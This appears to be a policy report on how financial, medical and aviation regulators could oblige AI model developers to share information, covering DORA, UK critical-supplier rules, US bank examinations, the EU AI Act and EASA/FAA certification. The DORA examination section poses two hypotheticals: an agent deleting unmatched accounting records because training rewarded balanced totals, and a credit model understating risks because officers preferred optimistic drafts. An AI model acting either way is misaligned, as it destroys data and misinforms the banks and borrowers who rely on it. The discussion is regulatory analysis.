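Each designated supplier has a lead overseer, which for all 19 is the European Banking Authority, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). The overseer can demand documents, summon the company's representatives to explain them, and inspect its premises. If the supplier refuses, the overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. In October, Sacra estimated Anthropic's annual rate of revenue at $80 billion. For a developer with that turnover, the maximum penalty would be about $2.2 million a day, or $400 million over six months. That is about 0.5% of a year's revenue, which is enough to make most companies comply with a request for documents.

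But the penalty applies only when a supplier obstructs the inquiry or fails to report on what it did afterwards. The overseer can only make recommendations, which the supplier can decline to follow if it explains why. According to Morgan Lewis, the authorities can then make the refusal public and, as a last resort, financial firms may have to suspend the service or end their contracts. The strongest sanction therefore works through the supplier's customers. At worst, a developer that ignored the recommendations would lose European banks as customers, but it could keep selling the same model to everyone else.

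Overseeing suppliers based outside the EU is also difficult. Financial firms can keep using a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. The overseer can inspect premises abroad only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority, once notified, doesn't object. Otherwise, it has to work from the documents it can get. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that some people doubt how much control this gives, even over cloud companies. The problem would be worse with American model developers, because most of the people who decide how to train their models work in the United States.

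DORA also protects a supplier's customers outside finance. Before making a recommendation, the overseer must give the supplier 30 days to provide evidence of how the recommendation would affect those customers, and must try to avoid disrupting them. This is sensible, since a games studio shouldn't lose its service because of a bank rule. But a developer could use this process to object to retraining a model for everyone and propose a separate version for banks.

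### Britain's nine critical suppliers

The British regime resembles the European one, but the Treasury chooses the suppliers. Since 1 January 2025, rules have let the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee designated suppliers and enforce their operational resilience, according to *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*, a note by the law firm Katten. In July 2026, the Treasury designated the first four suppliers, which belong to the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). None of the nine is a specialist model developer.

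The Treasury told firms that oversight covers only specific systemic services rather than their whole operations, and that it expects the number of designations to stay small. Google's designation therefore doesn't give British financial regulators oversight of how Gemini is trained. To oversee the training, they would have to show that it affects a service that British finance depends on.

Evidence that financial firms depend on outside AI suppliers is growing, although the figures measure different things. In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 survey, the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. Their next survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality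 systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). A third party could be a small fraud-software company or OpenAI, so the second figure shows that important systems rely on outside suppliers, but not how many developers are behind them. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the large economies, wrote in 2025 that authorities still lacked good data on these dependencies.

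Some people in Britain want the regime to go further. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate critical AI and cloud providers. In July Harriet Rees, the government's adviser on AI in banking, backed a proposal to consider bringing important AI suppliers under financial regulation, according to *英国银行拿不到顶级AI安全模型 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN.

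The same article describes British banks' attempts to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Only a few institutions had it, mainly the British branches of American banks, and the large domestic banks had no date for getting it. Anthropic said it was gradually extending access beyond the United States. A bank still waiting for access can't easily insist on an audit, which is a reasonable argument for having a regulator request one instead.

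### Examination without designation in the United States

US banking agencies can examine technology suppliers without designating them first. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hires another company for certain services, the bank's federal regulator can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify the regulator within 30 days. The services include clerical, bookkeeping, accounting and statistical work, and "similar functions". Congress was thinking of companies that posted cheques and computed interest, but using a model to draft credit memos or score borrowers could arguably qualify.

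The agencies examine the largest technology suppliers jointly and share the reports with client banks. They have also examined cloud companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. The agencies don't publish the names of the suppliers they examine, so a model developer may already be among them. If so, examiners would look only at its work for banks.

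Insurance works differently because the states regulate it. Their commissioners write common rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), but these rules are binding only in states that adopt them. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and about half the states had issued a version by 2025. It tells insurers to check third-party AI and, where appropriate, to include audit rights and cooperation with regulators in their contracts, so the pressure on suppliers again comes through their customers.

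The NAIC has also drafted a framework for overseeing suppliers directly. The draft, from late 2025, would have companies that supply data or models to insurers register with state regulators, who could then ask them for information. It was still a proposal at the start of 2026, and states would have to act on any final version. It seems aimed at companies that sell insurers pricing models or risk scores. If one of these companies built its score on a language model licensed from another developer, the framework might not cover that developer, because it supplies the scoring company and not the insurer.

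Since the 1990s, a Florida state commission has reviewed in depth the hurricane models that specialist companies sell to insurers. Its experts visit the modelling company, check the meteorology and the computer code, and keep trade secrets confidential. Insurers can use only models the commission has accepted to calculate hurricane losses when they file home-insurance rates. A financial regulator can therefore examine a supplier's model if it hires people with the right expertise. But hurricane modellers, like capsule makers, sell mostly to one industry, so they can hardly refuse. A developer of general-purpose models could refuse, because it would lose little business by giving up Florida's insurers.

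### How cloud companies came to accept audits

Cloud companies once resisted some of the demands that banks might now make of model developers. In the early 2010s, their standard contracts generally gave customers no right to inspect a data centre. The companies reasonably objected that visits from thousands of customers would make the buildings less secure.

In 2012 the Dutch central bank told financial firms that using the cloud was a form of outsourcing, so their contracts had to preserve the supervisor's right to examine the supplier. By 2013 Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to suitable terms for Dutch firms. The European Banking Authority issued recommendations on cloud outsourcing in 2017 and incorporated them into wider guidelines in 2019. It expected outsourcing contracts for important functions across the EU to include full access and audit rights.

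To reduce the number of separate audits each supplier faced, the guidelines also let banks audit a supplier together and use outside certificates, as long as they didn't rely on the certificates alone. A group of European banks and insurers, started by Deutsche Börse in 2017, later ran pooled audits of the large cloud companies. The cloud companies wrote special contract terms for financial customers, and Microsoft sold a compliance programme that gave them extra information and contact with its experts.

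This was a middle-strength spillover, because the cloud companies changed their terms for financial firms but didn't give other customers renting the same servers, such as games studios, a right to inspect them. The new terms followed the wording of the rules, so the case that the rules caused the change depends less on timing than usual.

| What helped with cloud companies | Does it hold for model developers in 2026? |
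|---|---|
| Supervisors insisted on audit rights | Yes in the EU, for critical functions |
| Banks had their own data centres and could stay there | Partly, since they can run open-weight models or do without |
| Suppliers wanted a large sector that was slow to buy | Less so, because developers have grown very fast without special terms |
| One audit answered most banks' questions | For security, yes; for behaviour, each bank uses the model differently |
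| Auditors had accepted security standards to check against | For security, yes; for a model's honesty or aims, hardly |
| The audited controls changed slowly | No, developers replace their leading models within months |

The precedent supports a fairly confident forecast about security and contract terms, because banks need the same clauses as before and many buy models through cloud companies that already offer those clauses. It gives much less reason to expect access to how models are trained. Pooled auditors checked who could enter a building and whether backups worked, and no cloud company had to reveal anything as valuable as the method for training a leading model.

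The audit rights did not solve every problem. In 2023 the US Treasury reported that banks still struggled to get enough information from cloud companies, and that smaller banks had little negotiating power. Progress was also slow, with seven years between the Dutch central bank's letter and the European guidelines, about five times as long as OpenAI kept GPT-5 available.

### What an examination would look for

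Financial authorities designed these regimes around service failures. The Star's *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) describes regulators' worry about an outage at a supplier that many banks share. The worry is reasonable, because third parties caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual DORA report, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026).

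Under DORA, the overseer must assess a supplier's security, availability, continuity, service quality, risk management, incident reporting and testing, as well as its support for customers who want to leave. If the authorities designated a model developer, examiners might ask whether a second data centre could take over after a fire, how soon banks would hear about a break-in, and whether a bank could take its data to a rival. They would probably also ask who can copy the model's weights.

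The question about weights could have effects outside finance. A developer can write separate contracts for banks, but if every customer uses the same model, it can't protect the weights only for banks. A recommendation to restrict employees' access or monitor the servers better would therefore benefit all customers, and anyone who might suffer if criminals stole the model. It would change how the developer secures the model, but not how the model behaves.

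An examination could get closer to training after an incident. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to reconcile its accounts, and the agent deletes records that don't match because that makes the totals balance. The loss of data is a technology incident whatever the cause. The overseer could ask the developer why the agent deleted the records, and the reason might be that training rewarded balanced totals. Since DORA allows recommendations on quality requirements and processes, the overseer could perhaps recommend a new test before each release. That would require a broad reading of rules written with patches and encryption in mind, and somebody would first have to notice the missing records.

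A fault that never interrupts the service is harder for supervisors to address. Suppose 200 banks use the same model for credit memos, and it has learned to understate the risks of commercial property because loan officers preferred optimistic drafts. All 200 could lend too much to the same kind of borrower at the same time. This is also concentration risk, and the Financial Stability Board warned in 2024 that widespread use of similar models could make financial firms behave alike. But DORA's designation criteria concern what would happen if a supplier's service failed or stopped. In this example, the service would work every day, and an examiner who checked its uptime, backups and exit plan could find nothing wrong.

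## The European Union's written duty on model developers to inform product makers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to inform every company that builds on the model, whatever that company's size or industry. This duty applies even if few companies depend on the model, whereas financial authorities can designate a supplier as critical only after showing that many firms depend on it. The Act calls a company that develops a model or a finished AI system and puts it on the market a "provider".

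### From a medical device to the model inside it

Suppose the triage company wants to sell its assistant in Europe. EU device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class, so an independent assessor, called a notified body, must check it before sale. This also makes the assistant "high-risk" under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs outside assessment. According to a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the Commission interprets that condition broadly in its draft guidelines, so some manufacturers may have more high-risk AI than they thought.

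The triage company sells the assistant under its own name, which makes it the provider of the high-risk system. It must manage risks, write technical documentation, build in logs and human oversight, and show that the assistant is accurate and robust. Training and testing data must also meet quality criteria, such as being representative of the people the system will serve. The company can show this for its own test cases, but not for data the developer collected.

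The developer's matching duty is in Article 53(1)(b). Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. The Act applies to developers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

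The European documentation is compulsory and goes to the device company, whereas the FDA's proposed master file would be voluntary and only the agency would read it. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, all of which are in the table below.

| Required item | What the triage company could learn |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the types of system the model suits | Whether the developer considers it suitable for clinical use |
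| Acceptable use policies | Whether the developer allows triage at all |
| Release date and methods of distribution | How old the model is, and where to rent or download it |
| Interaction with outside hardware or software | How it could connect to hospital records |
| Versions of relevant software | Which other programs it has to keep compatible |
| Architecture and number of parameters | The model's general type and size |
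| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether a long patient record fits |
| Licence | Whether it can build the model into a product for sale |
| Technical means of integration | Which instructions, tools and infrastructure it needs |
| Training, testing and validation data: type, provenance and curation | Perhaps whether the model has seen the test cases |

Most of this is product information that a developer would give any customer. Of the seven items in the FDA's proposed file, Annex XII clearly covers only architecture and the provenance of training data. It doesn't mention failures in health care, results for patient subgroups, guardrails, update commitments or audit logs. The company could reasonably argue that it needs some of these to have a "good understanding" of the model's limitations, but it would be relying on a general phrase rather than a listed item.

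Under Article 53(1)(a), the developer must also keep a much fuller file, which the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities can get. It covers the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation. Annex XI, which lists the file's contents, also requires the developer to state what it designed the model to optimise for and how it checked the data for bias. The triage company would benefit from seeing both. If the developer optimised for doctors' approval, for example, the company would know to check whether the assistant's answers sound too confident.

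### The Code of Practice and its form

Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply until an official technical standard replaces it. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, which the Commission published in July 2025, commits signatories to drawing up model documentation and giving the relevant parts to companies that build on the model. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the code. Meta had refused, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

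The code includes a model documentation form that covers the model's general properties, distribution, use, training process, data, computing power and energy consumption. The form marks each entry for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model, so the triage company gets only part of it. The developer describes the origin of the training data mostly by ticking boxes such as web crawling, user data or datasets obtained from third parties. The company can't tell from a tick beside "web crawling" whether the model was trained on its published case reports.

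A commitment to answer further questions may be more useful. Signatories must publish a contact point and supply additional information a customer needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. The company could use this to ask about case reports or known problems with dictated medical notes. Signatories also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years, which could help investigators if a patient is harmed after the developer has retired the model.

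The developer must also publish a summary of its training content, whether or not it has signed. The Commission's template calls for a list of the web domains the developer took the most content from, generally the top 10%. If a medical journal's site is on the list, the company should be suspicious of high scores on that journal's cases.

Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties if the licence is free and open, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose this risk. A company that downloads a smaller open model may therefore get only the public summary.

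### Trade secrets and refusals

The Act lets a developer protect its trade secrets but doesn't specify how much the developer can leave out. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The exact mix of training data and the method of filtering it probably qualify. A developer might also claim that a model's tendency to miss sepsis is a trade secret, but that would be harder to defend. Since Annex XII is a minimum list, the most sensible reading is that the developer can give less detail about an item, or require a confidentiality agreement, but can't leave the item out.

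If the developer refuses, the triage company can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. The complaint must give the facts and the provision the company thinks the developer has broken. The Commission can then demand documents and, since 2 August 2026, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of $80 billion, the maximum would be $2.4 billion, six times the maximum penalty under DORA.

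This gives a small customer much more leverage than its spending would, but it has limits. A medical regulator can reject the device but can't enforce Article 53, because only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Complaining could also damage the company's relationship with a supplier it needs, and the Act sets no deadline for the developer's answer. The Act also doesn't require developers to sell to device companies, so a developer that found their questions too burdensome could prohibit medical use.

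### Written agreements, and companies that modify models

Article 25(4) suits a device company's needs better than the general documentation does. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to "fully comply" with the Act. If the triage company has to show that its training data are representative, the developer should agree to give it enough information to do so.

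*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened this duty by adding "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply and by making breaches subject to fines. The exemption for free and open-source components still doesn't cover general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight model may therefore have to make an agreement with a company it has never heard of. It is hard to see how this would work when thousands of companies can download the model without asking.

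The Omnibus gave a more precise list of rights to companies that repurpose someone else's finished system for a high-risk use. If a hospital sets up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The amended Article 25(2) then requires the chatbot's original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the hospital access for testing. The list does not cover the triage company, because it builds its own system on a rented model, but the company could copy the wording into its contract.

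The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The written agreement under Article 25(4) has no such exception, but a developer that bans medical use probably won't sign one. Article 25(5), which protects trade secrets, mentions only paragraphs 2 and 3, but a recital explains that suppliers needn't compromise their trade secrets in written agreements either.

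A company that trains a model further can also take on a developer's duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines put the threshold at about one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Suppose the triage company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens (short pieces of text) from medical notes. This takes 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. If the original training took 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold is about 55,000 times that amount, so hardly any device company would reach it.

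A threshold based only on computing power can miss important changes, because a little extra training can change a model's behaviour considerably. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases risks. A company that trained a model to be more agreeable could then become its provider even if the training used little computing power.

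### Cars, aircraft and machinery

The Act treats products differently depending on which section of Annex I lists their safety law. Medical devices are in Section A, so the high-risk rules apply to them directly. Cars and aircraft are in Section B. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions, not including Article 25, apply to high-risk AI in these products. Instead, when the Commission writes detailed rules under car or aviation law, it must take account of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. The Omnibus extended this obligation to more parts of aviation law, where the aviation safety agency has already proposed its own rules.

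The requirements that carry over are in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, but the duty to make a written agreement is in Section 3. A carmaker may therefore have to meet rules about data quality without a right to the developer's help, unless new car rules provide one.

Article 53 should still help carmakers, because it binds the model developer rather than the carmaker. But it partly defines what the developer must provide by what customers need to meet their obligations "pursuant to this Regulation", and the Regulation imposes almost no obligations for high-risk AI in cars. The developer could argue that it owes the carmaker only a general understanding of the model and the Annex XII items.

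The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. These will reflect the technical requirements and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but the Omnibus doesn't list Article 25 among the rules they must reflect. A company that puts a language model in an industrial robot will therefore have much the same work to do as before, but a weaker claim to information from its supplier.

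The European Parliament wanted to move all the product laws in Section A to Section B, including those on medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary. The final text moved only machinery. The Commission's separate proposal of December 2025 to revise device law would move medical devices to Section B as well.

Even for devices and other products in Section A, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements, including those in Article 25, where product law already protects people as well as the Act does. It must specify those areas by August 2027. Limiting the written agreement requirement on these grounds would be difficult to justify, because device law requires manufacturers to control their suppliers but doesn't require a model developer to answer the manufacturer.

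### Supplier duties three years before customer duties

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI but not the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 53, for newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine their developers |
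| 2 August 2027 | Article 53, for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as scoring people's credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products, including medical devices |

The triage assistant may have to comply before most other devices, because emergency patient triage is also one of the listed uses, whose rules start in December 2027. The Omnibus specifies which assessment procedure applies to a product in both groups, but not which start date, so a cautious company would plan for the earlier one.

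Most device makers' own duties under the Act begin three years after the developer's duty to inform them. This gap weakens the developer's duty, because a developer can argue that its customers don't yet have high-risk obligations for its documentation to support. Device makers do have obligations under device law, but Article 53 refers only to obligations under the AI Act.

The gap also lets developers settle on a way of writing these documents before the most demanding readers arrive. If a notified body rejects a triage assistant because nobody can describe its training data, the device company has a concrete reason to ask the model developer for more information. But until 2028, no notified body will apply the Act's data rules to medical devices, and many customers will accept a completed form without testing whether it is useful. The AI Office could check the documents itself, but unlike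 a device company, it doesn't need them to get a product approved.

Many of the models will also have been shut down by the time the rules for medical devices begin. GPT-5, for example, came out a few days after Article 53 took effect and is scheduled to be shut down about 20 months before those rules begin.

Model retirement also affects the Act's grace period. A device maker that puts its first unit on the market before the rules start can keep selling that design without complying until it changes the design significantly. A triage company could qualify by launching in July 2028. But if its model lasts only 16 months, as GPT-5 did, the company will have to replace it by the end of 2029. Replacing the model may well count as a significant change, in which case the developer's release schedule would determine when the device company had to comply.

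Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI and that the Omnibus was more cosmetic than substantive and mainly delayed obligations. This view of the Omnibus seems right for many device makers, whose duties are much the same but start later. It is less true for model developers, because the changes to Article 25 will eventually require more of them.

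The extra time could help if officials use it to make the contracts clearer. In June 2026 the AI Office was still drafting guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by the Brussels think tank CERRE. Schnurr argues in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* that clearer rules on sharing information would reduce legal uncertainty, and that voluntary contract terms from the AI Office could help make such sharing common. Standard terms would help small device companies most.

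### Dividing duties by control and foreseeability

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, defends dividing duties between developers and their customers according to four criteria: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Control means that whoever controls a part of the system should be responsible for it. The developer controls the training data and built-in safeguards, while the hospital controls who uses the assistant and whether a nurse checks its output. Foreseeability means that a duty should fall on whoever can reasonably foresee and prevent the harm. A developer can foresee that a language model will invent facts, and a device company can foresee what an invented lab result might do in an emergency department.

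The division works well when the same company controls the cause of a fault and can foresee its effects. If the device company writes a bad triage rule for chest pain, it should fix the rule. But if the model underrates pain in elderly patients because of the text it learned from, the device company can foresee the harm but can't retrain the model, and the developer who can may never have thought about triage. Teichmann's answer is to use the developer's model card in the device company's own risk assessment.

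He also describes Article 53 as requiring developers to put suitable risk-mitigation measures in place before release, which overstates the text. The article requires documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary, and the duty to reduce risks applies only to models with systemic risk. If a model without systemic risk underrates pain in elderly patients, its developer can meet the information duty by documenting the fault, without ever fixing it.

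Hacker and Holweg would also divide the testing. The developer would test the base model on standard benchmarks, and the customer would test its adapted version in the setting where people will use it. If the developer kept the base version available, investigators could run the same case on both and see where a harmful answer came from. This would be fairer than guessing, but developers would have to keep old models for longer than they do now.

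One objection to this approach is that a general document can't answer each sector's specific questions. The triage company wants to know how often the model misses sepsis in patients over 80 when a nurse dictates the notes in a hurry. A carmaker wants to know whether the model understands a driver shouting over road noise. A developer with customers in fifty industries can't anticipate all these questions, and a document that covered them all would be too long to use.

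The Act partly addresses this by adding an individual agreement to the general document when the use is high-risk. The agreement works for information the developer already has. If nobody has measured how often the model misses sepsis, the agreement can give the device company access to run the test, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige the developer to run it.

The Act also doesn't ensure that a developer's customers learn about one another's accidents. According to CERRE (2025), providers of ordinary general-purpose models and the companies that build on them don't have to share information about serious incidents. If one device company finds that the model misses sepsis and tells the developer, the developer doesn't have to warn its other customers. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the authorities, but they don't have to tell customers.

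While lawmakers were still debating the Act, CEPS (2022), another Brussels think tank, suggested instead that the law discourage companies from building high-risk systems on general-purpose models that they access through an interface. Device makers would then have had more reason to run models themselves, but fewer models to choose from.

### Is this spillover?

Article 53 requires developers to give documentation to companies that make homework helpers as well as those that make triage assistants, so the duty would remain even if the EU abolished its rules for medical devices. Even when a device company reads it, a document that contains only the Annex XII items is therefore the result of Article 53, which binds developers directly and is separate from the device rules.

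The written agreement is harder to classify because Article 25(4) also binds the developer directly, but only if the customer's system is high-risk. Most medical AI is high-risk because device law requires outside assessment. If lawmakers moved a type of device into the lowest risk class, the developer's duty to the device's maker would usually disappear, even if Article 25 stayed the same. The content of the agreement also depends on the customer's duties. The requirement therefore works much like spillover, except that the developer risks a fine as well as the loss of a customer.

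Once the rules for devices apply, comparing what developers give different customers could help separate the two effects. Article 53 is enough to explain device companies and games studios receiving the same completed form, but if device companies also receive clinical failure reports and access for testing, the high-risk rules are probably responsible. Both articles require developers to share information or provide access, not to change the model, so any retraining that followed would be the developer's own choice.

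## Cars and aircraft: rules that favour purpose-built models

Carmakers and aircraft makers have a weaker legal claim than device makers to a model developer's help, because the AI Act leaves most of their duties to vehicle and aviation law. But they may not need that help if they keep general-purpose models away from brakes and flight controls. Aviation authorities want evidence of how a model was trained, and a company that can't get it from the developer can train a small model of its own instead. Strict rules would then keep general-purpose models out of the most dangerous uses without changing how those models are built.

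The evidence from aviation mostly fits this hypothesis. Cars are a harder case, because several companies have built driving systems from general-purpose models.

### Learning assurance for a runway detector

Suppose an avionics company builds a camera system that uses a neural network to find the runway and highlight it on the pilots' display. In ordinary aviation software, engineers write a requirement, write code to meet it and test the code against it, so an auditor can trace any line of code back to its requirement. An auditor can't trace a neural network's behaviour this way, because it comes from numbers set during training.

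Some of the usual tests also stop working for neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives the example of structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants companies to use learning assurance instead. This is planned, systematic work to show that a company has found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the trained model meets its requirements and copes with inputs it hasn't seen before. The avionics company would have to do roughly the following:

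1. Write requirements for the detector, such as how often it must find the runway and from what distance.
2. Define the operating domain, meaning the conditions the detector is built for. These might include daylight, light rain, paved runways and a certain range of approach angles.
3. Manage the data. The company collects images that cover the whole domain, checks the labels, keeps the test images separate, and records each step from the raw footage to the finished model.
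4. Estimate how much worse the detector could perform on new images than on the ones it has already processed.
5. Fix the configuration. The company freezes the trained model, shows that it behaves the same on the aircraft's computer, and analyses the impact of any later change to that computer.

A general-purpose model that can interpret images might also find runways. The company could write requirements for it, define its operating domain, and keep its configuration fixed by downloading an open-weight model. The main obstacle would be the training data, which came from a large part of the public web. Nobody chose those images to cover foggy approaches or checked that their captions were correct.

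Even if the developer disclosed every training record, the avionics company couldn't check billions of images and pages of text against its operating domain. It needs data collected for its purpose, whereas the triage company could make good use of a better description of the training data.

For the most critical functions, more testing can't easily make up for the missing evidence. In airliners, a failure classed as hazardous should happen less than about once in ten million flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a company would need about 30 million flight hours without a failure. Even with a thousand detectors flying non-stop, that would take more than three years. Authorities therefore rely heavily on evidence of how a company built a system.

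EASA's early limits exclude general-purpose models in other ways. Aviation engineers grade functions from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and only if the model was trained on labelled examples before installation. Developers of large language models mostly train them to predict unlabelled text, and then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

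### EASA's proposal leaves generative AI for later

On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them under their supervision, and applies to models that learn from data with or without labels. It includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA plans to extend the framework to reinforcement learning and generative AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

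EASA promised a second notice in 2026 to fit the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Comments on the first notice closed in March. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet published its responses or the second notice.

The notice leaves out generative AI but doesn't ban it, and EASA can still agree special conditions with a company for a particular project. But a small detector has a fairly clear route to approval and a language model doesn't, which gives a company choosing between them a good reason to choose the detector.

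EASA's concept papers, which are guidance rather than law, show where the rules may go next. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of the third paper, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and facts) and advanced automation with little or no human involvement. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, says the draft also covers large language models and would allow companies to use off-the-shelf models after careful evaluation of their performance, with strict limits on how critical the function is.

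If that approach survives, aviation companies could use language models for minor functions. But it would reduce the pressure on developers, because an aviation company can evaluate a model's performance without knowing much about its training.

The duties also fall on aviation companies. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the new rules, lists the affected organisations, which include companies with design or production approvals, aircraft operators, maintenance organisations, air traffic services and training schools, but not developers of AI models.

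### The US approach, one project at a time

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is starting with individual projects rather than general AI rules, according to its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024. The agency applies existing safety requirements unless they prove inadequate, and makes the system's designer responsible for showing that it is safe. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA is addressing learned AI first, and requires separate safety assurance for each new version, which is close to a ban on unannounced updates, at least for anything installed in an aircraft.

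The FAA and an applicant settle new questions in an issue paper, which records what evidence the agency will accept for the applicant's project. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The function is level D, meaning a failure would have only minor effects, and the pilot can ignore the advice. Even so, Collins described the network's design and operating domain, how the company collected and prepared the training data, the training procedure and the test results. A Collins engineer quoted in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) said the company worked with the FAA for over a year.

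Collins could describe all this because it had trained the network itself. A company that rented a language model to suggest altitudes would need much of this information from the model's developer to win approval.

The FAA may eventually rely less on such information. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is uneasy about a draft industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, because it focuses more on the development process than on the finished model. The FAA would prefer evidence of properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input. But it also wants to know whether the data used to build the model covered all valid inputs, which is hard to establish for a model trained on the web. The roadmap mentions a possible standard for validating some algorithms as black boxes but gives no date.

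The draft standard covers only levels C and D. In 2025 the target for publishing it was June 2026, but by that month the target had moved to the end of the year, according to ELISA's workshop slides, *AI-based Tooling* (2026). The FAA's roadmap scheduled papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026 and gave no date for more general guidance. Congress is also considering a bill that would make the FAA publish a plan to improve the issue paper process, according to *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026).

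Industry doesn't want regulators to extend their rules to the underlying models. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* recommends judging AI by its role in the whole system "rather than by regulating the model itself". This is sensible for safety, but it would require very little of model developers.

Limited computing power is another reason to use small models. Collins replaced an algorithm that needed a lot of computing power with a network that needed less, and a large language model would not have achieved that. A runway detector has to process many images a second on an aircraft's computer. Some of these companies would have trained small models without any rules, so regulators are only partly responsible for the exclusion of general-purpose models.

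### A maintenance assistant and the person who checks it

Language models can enter aviation more easily through work on the ground. A technician might type a fault code into an assistant built on a rented language model and add that the fault appears only after landing. The assistant would search the manuals and past repairs, then suggest replacing a sensor. The Lufthansa Group has investigated a troubleshooting assistant of this kind in partnership with the agency, according to EASA (2025).

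In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explained when such a tool should need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its job. The tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

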